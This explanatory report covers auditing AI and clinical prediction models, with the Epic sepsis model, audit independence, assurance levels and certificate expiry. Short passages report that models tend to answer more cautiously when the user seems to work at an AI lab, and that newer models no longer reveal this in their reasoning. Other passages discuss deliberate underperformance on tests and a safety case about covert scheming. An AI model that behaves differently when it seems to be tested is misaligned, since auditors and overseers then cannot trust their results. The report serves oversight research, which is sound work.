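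A yearly index scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers replaced or rewrote all but 9 of the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored a different set of companies. They also had to find the information themselves for 6 companies that submitted no report. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

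The companies published many evaluations of their main models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Companies get credit for reproducibility in the index only if they release the code and prompts they used. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This is a serious omission, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. The index measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent records and show them to an auditor, but a hospital or regulator that has only the public documents would still lack this information.

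### Three ways to repeat a test

People use "replication" for at least three different exercises, and a disagreement means something different in each.

The easiest check is to rerun the developer's own test with the same model, data and settings. The triage model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so a rerun on the 80,000 visits should find exactly 24 misses. If it does, the developer reported the test accurately. The test may still be flawed, since a rerun repeats any mistake in deciding which patients needed intensive care. If the rerun finds a different number, such as 31, someone used the wrong version or an unrecorded setting, or made an error in the analysis. It makes sense to do this check first, because until the numbers match, a difference found in any other test is hard to interpret.

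An auditor can also rebuild the test independently. A new team works from the written description, pulls the records itself, writes its own code and decides how to handle unclear cases, such as patients who transferred to another hospital. If the results match, that shows the original result doesn't depend on an undocumented choice in the developer's code. If they differ, the developer may have made an error, or the description may have allowed two reasonable readings.

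Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same encounters under three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the international consensus definition and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures, so nobody could enforce a contract that requires "an AUROC of at least 0.88" without naming a definition.

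The third exercise is to test the model on data from recent patients at the place that will use it. If the result matches the developer's figure, the claim holds there for now. A different result doesn't prove that the developer's figure was false, because the patients or the way staff record data may differ. Whatever the cause, the decision to deploy should rest on the local figure. A hospital that finds 9 misses per 100 patients should not use the model as it stands, even if the developer's figure of 3 per 100 was accurate elsewhere.

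### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test of a medical model was of one that predicts sepsis. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

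In June 2021, about three years after the model's release, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes across 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and earlier studies.

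They also looked at the alerts a clinician would have seen, using the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct.

The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients it could most plausibly have helped. They make up 7 percent of everyone with sepsis, but MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) mistakenly reported the 7 percent as the share of clinician-missed cases that the model caught. Errors like this are a good reason for a record to give counts as well as percentages.

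Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration "hypothetical" and said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team, while doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one. It said hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that the model would likely have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula.

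The argument about thresholds doesn't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases. Tuning was also limited because the first version had fixed coefficients, as Dutta and colleagues note. A hospital could choose when alerts fired but apparently not how the model ranked its patients. The 183 patients support Epic's case better. Finding each one would have taken about 38 alerts, and a hospital could reasonably decide that this was worth it.

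Most of the disagreement seems to come from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Wong told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned to find the patients who would be billed for sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

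Epic's figure therefore measured how well the score agreed with what doctors already thought. A hospital buying an early warning system needs to know whether the score is high before doctors notice sepsis. In a later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when tested using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

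The 2021 study had a weakness as a replication. It changed the patients and the definition at the same time, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each, though both probably contributed. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Epic pointed to work at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, that reported benefits from sepsis warnings. Both kinds of finding can be true, since a mediocre warning can still prompt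 someone to look at a patient sooner.

Epic has since replaced the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, so the paper can't have been the original reason for the change. The new version, released in 2022, uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients.

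This time an outside test largely confirmed the vendor's figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. They also ran the first version silently, and the new one performed better at every site. That comparison is much cleaner than the one in 2021 because both versions scored the same patients against the same definition.

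The good result depends on each site's threshold and on which cases are counted. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one site had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't copy another's setting. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers also discarded scores from the first hour for patients with no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable then. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases from the study. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42 percent of sepsis there instead of 60. This known weakness belongs on the model card, since it would affect a hospital with a slow laboratory more than one with a fast one.

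As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the original version, according to Epic's figures in the same paper. If a hospital among them cited the 2026 results, its evidence would be about a different model with nearly the same name.

### When the same question gets different answers

The triage and sepsis models give the same score for the same inputs, but a language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another. A single run of a test may therefore not show how reliable the language model is.

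Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, then calculated the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, would all be right. A model that answers correctly five times out of six scores 83 percent on a single try. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers avoid the mistake, so the chance that all four are right is 33 percent. For each group, the researchers multiplied these chances across the four variants to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right.

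The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 85.8 percent on the 16-answer measure, which requires every answer to be right. The drop can be much larger for models that score nearly as well on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures.

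Running each question again would find only some of these failures. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries. Rewording the questions exposes the consistent failures. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which led to 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together led to only 11 wrong answers. A developer who tested only one of those three would have reported a near-perfect result. An auditor should therefore ask for repeated runs, variants of each question, and the raw counts from both.

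The benchmark is harder for AI than typical work because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. Individual human testers also made mistakes. They got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and nobody asked them to answer every variant four times.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

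Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it passed every test. How much this proves depends on the number of tests, and a simple rule relates the two.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

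A hundred clean trials therefore support at most a claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer then needs about 47,000 trials with no second failure. Kelly and colleagues report a similar calculation for their best models, which solved all 136 groups at least once. The 95 percent interval for that perfect score extends down to 97.3 percent. The 3/*n* rule gives a slightly higher lower limit of 97.8 percent because it puts the whole 5 percent error probability on one side.

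The rule assumes independent trials, but test sets often violate this assumption. If a developer writes 7,500 questions and makes four variants of each, a model that fails one variant is somewhat more likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups for the top 12 models. At 0.20, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 3 × 0.20, or 1.6. The 30,000 trials then count as 18,750, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,250. Exact repeats can add even less information. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 97.5 percent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it failed nearly the same questions each time and the repeats revealed almost nothing new.

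The grader also has to detect failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Kelly and colleagues had a second model recheck the answers their automated grader had marked wrong, which flagged about 3 percent as possibly right. For a claim that failures are rare, marking a wrong answer right is the more dangerous mistake, so an auditor should recheck a sample of the answers marked right.

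Only patients who needed intensive care count toward the triage model's miss rate, since the model can't miss anyone else. The hospital sees about 400 of them a year. Even if the model never missed one, the hospital would need 75 years of records to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Seventy-five hospitals could collect as many cases in one year by pooling their records, but the Epic model's performance varied so much between hospitals that a pooled figure might not hold at any particular hospital.

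## Carrying out an independent audit

The triage model's card lists claims for an auditor to check, beginning with the 3 percent miss rate. The steps of an audit come in roughly the same order for a hospital model as for a large AI company, though the auditor has far more to examine at the company.

### Fixing the claims

Before testing, the auditor writes down each claim and the result that would refute it. One claim might be that Triage 2.3, with its threshold at 10 percent, misses fewer than 5 percent of the adults who need intensive care within a day. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to hold companies to outside standards, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives an auditor almost nothing to verify.

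An accurate finding can still mislead people who apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a developer may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal version with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. An audit of the public chatbot gives no evidence about the internal version. At the hospital, an audit of the score alone would miss a fault in the screen that displays it to the nurse. The claims should cover the whole system that people rely on, or state what the audit leaves out.

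### Choosing and paying the auditor

Definitions of "third-party audit" vary. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term for audits by reviewers who have no contract with the organization they audit, and call auditors who do have one second parties. By that definition, the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 are second parties. Brundage and colleagues count auditors with a contract as third parties but want rules to protect the auditors' independence.

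Rules in other fields usually treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least ten of them to stay within the 10 percent limit. That may be difficult with so few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. But some other work creates a new conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which meant Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

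Auditors can also depend on a developer without taking its money. Many evaluation groups are non-profits that need the developer's goodwill to get early access to its next model, so they could lose their work if they write a harsh report.

A cooling-off period should apply to people moving between the auditor and the developer in either direction. An auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a former employee may end up judging their own work. Brundage and colleagues don't set a length, because a long wait could exclude too many of the few people with the right skills. They would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. The lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

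In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). She worries that evaluators who share an office with the staff will become reluctant to criticize them. The United States already uses embedded inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest banks, but those inspectors work under a regulator's authority and don't need the company's permission to return.

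The more basic remedy is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor. This could be an insurer, a regulator with a dedicated fund, or an industry body that collects a levy. Insurers have a particular reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well each works. Some of the clearest evidence that the arrangement matters comes from a randomized experiment on factory pollution in India.

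### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants chose and paid the private firm that audited them. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking those measurements.

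*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement in 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants to use the new arrangement for two years and assigned each of these an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900), while other plants reported paying about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

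The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the experiment, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare audit reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' readings showed that 59 percent did. The auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73 percent of plants. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining.

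The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mainly because the worst polluters released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

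The changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but the experiment did not randomize that change separately. A regulator that copied only the flat fee can't assume it would get the same result.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI auditing differs from pollution auditing in several ways. Two engineers can measure the same chimney a few days apart using the same procedure, but much of what an AI auditor judges has no agreed procedure, so a disagreement between two auditors doesn't show which is wrong. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. The invented hospital is closer to Gujarat than a frontier developer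 is, because a second auditor could recount the missed patients in a random fifth of the records.

### Agreeing access

The auditor and the company should agree in writing on what the auditor may see, since each kind of access supports different claims.

| Access | A claim it can support | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model misses fewer than 5 percent of the patients in these records | Whether users get the same version; abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
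| Outputs of a version without safeguards | Even with its filters off, the model failed these hacking tasks | Whether a more skilled tester would have succeeded |
| Model internals, such as weights and activations | The auditor found no sign that the model deliberately did badly on the tests | Whether the company followed its own rules |
| Internal records and staff | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release procedure | Anything missing from the records, including undisclosed models |

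Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had access only to outputs and rarely, if ever, saw internals or training documents. The researchers want access deep enough to convince a sceptical outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights.

The two positions are compatible if the minimum access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can count the triage model's misses without seeing its weights. But outputs alone can't establish that a model has no hidden dangerous ability, so a developer that claims this should have to give auditors more access. It can limit the risk of leaks by having auditors work on its premises or by dividing the most sensitive material among them. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company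 refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Testing and interviewing

The auditor could run a local test of the triage model on the last six months of hospital records. The auditor should also confirm that the hospital is using the version under test, for example by running old cases through the archived copy and checking whether it reproduces the logged scores.

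With a general-purpose model, the auditor also tries to get around the safeguards as an attacker would. The company should promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, so the next audit can reuse them.

General-purpose models may also respond differently to testers. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to detect.

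Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, because they knew the date of each audit and could run their pollution controls that day. The engineers' unannounced visits reduced this problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants AI auditors to do something equivalent by sampling the model's behavior when nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can run tests and also sample ordinary use to check whether the test results carry over to it.

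Interviews help the auditor find out whether people follow the written procedures. At the hospital, the auditor would ask nurses how often they overrule the score and what they do when the oxygen reading is late, then compare their answers with the logs. At a developer, the auditor might ask who could have stopped the last release and whether anyone tried. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

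Staff also need to be able to speak freely. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who represented the US aviation regulator inside the company reported "undue pressure" from management, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present.

### Corrections, the report and follow-up

The company should see a draft, because auditors make mistakes. The developer of the triage model might point out that the auditor counted four patients as missed although a doctor had seen them at once. The auditor can check this and correct the number. If the developer instead asks the auditor to change "unsafe" to "an area for improvement", it is trying to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's responses and how the auditor handled them, and sending unresolved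 disputes to arbitration.

The audit report should state its scope and exclusions, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the level of confidence, the conditions under which the conclusions remain valid, and its recommendations. The company's board gets the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public may get only a summary, and the auditor should attest that it is fair.

Redactions are likely to cause conflict. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right undermines the audit from the start. That seems too strict, since a report could contain instructions for an attack. A better safeguard is to let the auditor say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this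 after reading an unredacted document from a developer.

Each recommendation needs a responsible person and a deadline, and the auditor should repeat the failed test after the fix. If a hospital changes its intake form because oxygen readings arrived late, for example, the auditor should check that the readings now arrive on time and that the change hasn't delayed something else.

### Four levels of assurance

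Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in the conclusions of an audit of a frontier developer. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The cost figures below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the audit can still miss |
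|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; logs; decision records; interviews; reruns of some company tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
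| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

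An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through a model's public interface produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

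A January 2026 paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. The main obstacle is that auditors have to know the evidence leaves out nothing important. For example, an employee can turn off a safety feature in moments or carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick. Auditors could rule out large secret training runs by accounting for all of a company's computing power, but the methods for proving what its chips have computed need more research.

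Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince a determined sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Researchers have tested a system that lets an auditor evaluate a model while both sides keep their secrets, but only on small models outside commercial use. The auditor would also need a reliable way to detect changes continuously, since a company could alter a model the day after an inspection. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon.

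### What outsiders could check at DeepMind

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) shows how much reviewers can do with little access. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the team otherwise relied on published material.

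The reviewers could check the argument's reasoning. Two of them took separate branches, listed every doubt they found, and then criticized each other's work. The team also checked whether the cited sources supported the claims, and looked for counter-examples. One step in the argument was that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' counter-example was a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers even though nobody had been hiding anything.

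The auditors could not check what DeepMind's published safety case left undefined. It gave no definition of severe harm, so they used their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which Google employees would use it, or how anyone would oversee that use. They had no hazard analysis to examine. They didn't know whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it deployed the model or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps they found may be in what DeepMind published and not in its internal work.

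The team spent much of its effort reconstructing missing material. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for what it needed. Anyone who commissions a review can avoid this by requiring the developer to supply a description of the system and its users, the definition of harm, the hazard analysis and the decision at stake before the work begins. The reviewers also recommend that each person judge the case independently before reading the developer's assessment or talking with the group.

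### False comfort and box-ticking

Critics of auditing worry that a certificate will make people less careful while the audit behind it finds little. Companies work to satisfy a checklist once it becomes the target, and auditors can complete it without noticing a danger it doesn't mention. Some professionals interviewed by Groves and colleagues said standards already constrain their work in this way. Financial auditing still has the same problem after more than a century. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US oversight board's inspections have repeatedly found auditors following procedures without enough attention to detail. Many people also believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

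The Gujarat data allow a rough estimate of how often a reported pass was true. Under the old system, the engineers found about 56 percent of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85 percent. A reported pass was therefore true at most 66 percent of the time (56 divided by 85). Someone who assumed, without an audit, that every plant complied would have been right 56 percent of the time, so the audits added little. Under the new arrangement, the same calculation gives at most 92 percent, compared with about 62 percent without an audit.

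These figures support the critics' view of badly designed audits, but they also show that better incentives can make an audit much more informative. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state their level of assurance, so that readers don't mistake a three-week test for a full investigation. Under their proposal, auditors would be free to choose their methods and widen the scope when they notice something unexpected. An oversight body would inspect the auditors, for instance by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw their credentials.

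Supporters can also reply that the alternative to an audit is trusting the company. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. This strongly supports outside scrutiny, even though it doesn't justify a weak audit.

### Who is qualified

No accepted qualification for AI auditors exists, so nobody can count how many are qualified. The 15 professionals and experts interviewed for *Going pro?* agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Groves and colleagues also warn that certification is "not a silver bullet".

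Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Most of this work concerned models, and few of the staff had examined how a whole company manages risk. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would further limit how many audits the available experts could carry out.

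Training academics and pairing specialist groups with large accounting or law firms could increase the supply of auditors. Audits of medical models are probably easier to staff, since university hospitals already employ people who can test them, as the studies of Epic's sepsis model showed.

### Telling a weak report from a strong one

Suppose the hospital receives a report that concludes, "We reviewed the developer's documentation and found no evidence of material safety problems." This could be true even if the auditor ran no tests. A stronger report might be less reassuring but give the hospital something to act on. For example, it might state that the auditor ran Triage 2.3 on six months of the hospital's records, that the model missed 9 of the 200 patients who needed intensive care, and that 200 patients are too few to rule out a miss rate above the 5 percent limit.

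A reader can look for the following signs of a strong report:

- It identifies the version, settings and dates, and explains how the auditor confirmed that users get the same version.
- It separates what the auditor tested from what the company merely stated.
- It lists the access that the auditor asked for and did not get, and how this limits the conclusions.
- It gives the criteria, with proof that the auditor set them before testing, and the raw counts.
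- It discloses who chose and paid the auditor, what share of the auditor's income the client provides, and any other work for that client.
- It includes the company's objections and the auditor's answers.
- A named lead auditor has signed it.
- It records which earlier recommendations the company has carried out, and whether the auditor retested them.

An audit report with no serious criticism may still be sound, but the reader should check whether the auditor ran any test that a bad model or a careless company would have failed.

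## Setting the expiry date and the test for renewal

An audit finding describes a model as it was when the auditor tested it. A hospital using the finding has to decide how long to rely on it and what the hospital must show for renewal. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also asked for a stated validity period.

### Three ways for a permission to end

The simplest expiry clause names a date, such as 31 December for Triage 2.3. The auditor can then schedule the work in advance, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But a fixed date doesn't account for changes to the model. If the developer ships a new version on 2 January, the permission could cover it for almost a year based on a test of the old version.

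Instead of setting a fixed date, a clause can list events that end the permission, such as a new version, a new use or a serious incident. This ties expiry to the reasons evidence stops being reliable. But it works only for events that are listed in advance and reported. The staff who know about a new use are often the ones who would lose access to the model if they reported it. Gradual changes, such as an aging patient population, produce no event to report, so they need a statistical trigger.

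Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate loses status when the facts behind it change. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and defines what counts as a material change. The company keeps a current record of these conditions and warns the auditor of planned changes. After a material change, the certificate carries a flag or drops to a lower status until someone reviews the change.

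Restricting how a model may be used can be a milder step than letting its approval expire. If the share of triage patients with an oxygen reading falls below the 95 percent on the model card, the hospital could let a score move a patient up the queue but not down while staff fix the intake form. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would record the model's status in a digitally signed certificate with an expiration date, which hospitals, insurers and regulators could look up.

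Brundage and colleagues point out that organizations with an information security certificate already have to keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. But AI developers may update their products far more often than companies in other regulated industries, and a model's behavior can change gradually. Auditors could not keep up if they reopened the certificate after every update, so Brundage and colleagues warn them against over-reacting.

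The three designs work well together. Zietsman argues that any document governing an AI system should state the events that end its validity, an interval after which it lapses regardless, and the person who must start the revalidation. The named person is the easiest to leave out, but without one, people can keep using the model after an event has formally ended the permission.

### Deciding which changes count

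Zietsman explains that DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, distinguishes three cases for a tool that has already been qualified. If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all the same as before, it needs no requalification. If only the environment has changed, the tool stays qualified provided the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the requirements still apply. If the tool has changed, the applicant must requalify it, but an impact analysis determines which parts of the earlier work still hold.

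At the hospital, a new intake form would be a change of environment, so the hospital would have to show that the oxygen readings still reach the model on time. Triage 2.4 would be a changed tool, and the impact analysis might show that the auditor can rely on the earlier interviews with nurses but has to repeat the test of missed patients.

Under DO-330, the significance of a change depends on whether it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the purpose of the certification, not on its size. When the hospital cut the threshold from 15 to 10 percent, it changed only one number, but that changed which patients see a doctor at once. A redesign of the login page could change thousands of lines of code without affecting any patient.

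The comparison with aviation has limits. Zietsman applies it to the documents that govern AI systems, because aviation's methods don't work for the systems themselves, which can give different outputs for the same input. A customer who uses a language model over the internet may also be unable to tell which of the three cases applies. For example, one of the models in Facchini's audit kept its name for a year while its pattern of bias changed.

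*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a finer way to sort changes. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, marked as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change is classed as a patch, minor or major. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Each response is one step milder for a relevant component. For a peripheral component, a major change requires a review, and smaller changes require no action.

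This would save a lot of repeated testing, though Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the scheme. The scheme also classifies changes partly by size, which DO-330 avoids, so someone could class the new threshold as a patch and give it only a short review. It sets no limit on how far small changes can add up, and Srivastava leaves each organization to set its own. Without a limit, a developer that updates its model every week could replace most of it in a year without ever making a "major" change.

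Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but Brundage and colleagues write that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification in AI. One option is to agree beforehand which changes will trigger it. Zietsman describes the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer defines the kinds of changes its medical algorithm may undergo and the performance levels that would require a new submission. A plan for the triage model might let the developer retrain it on newer records as long as it passes a fixed test, and require new permission for any other change.

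### Choosing the interval

Suppose that events which invalidate the evidence arrive at random, on average once in six months, and nobody notices them until the next renewal. Let *r* be the rate, here 1/6 per month, and *T* the length of the permission in months. The chance that the evidence has already failed *t* months after the test is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding this up over the whole term, from 0 to *T*, gives the expected time on invalid evidence:

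*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

For a 12-month permission, this is 12 − 6 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 6.8 months. The table gives the result for other intervals.

| Length of permission | Expected months on invalid evidence | Share of the term | Months per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08 | 8% | 0.9 |
| 3 months | 0.64 | 21% | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 37% | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 6.8 | 57% | 6.8 |

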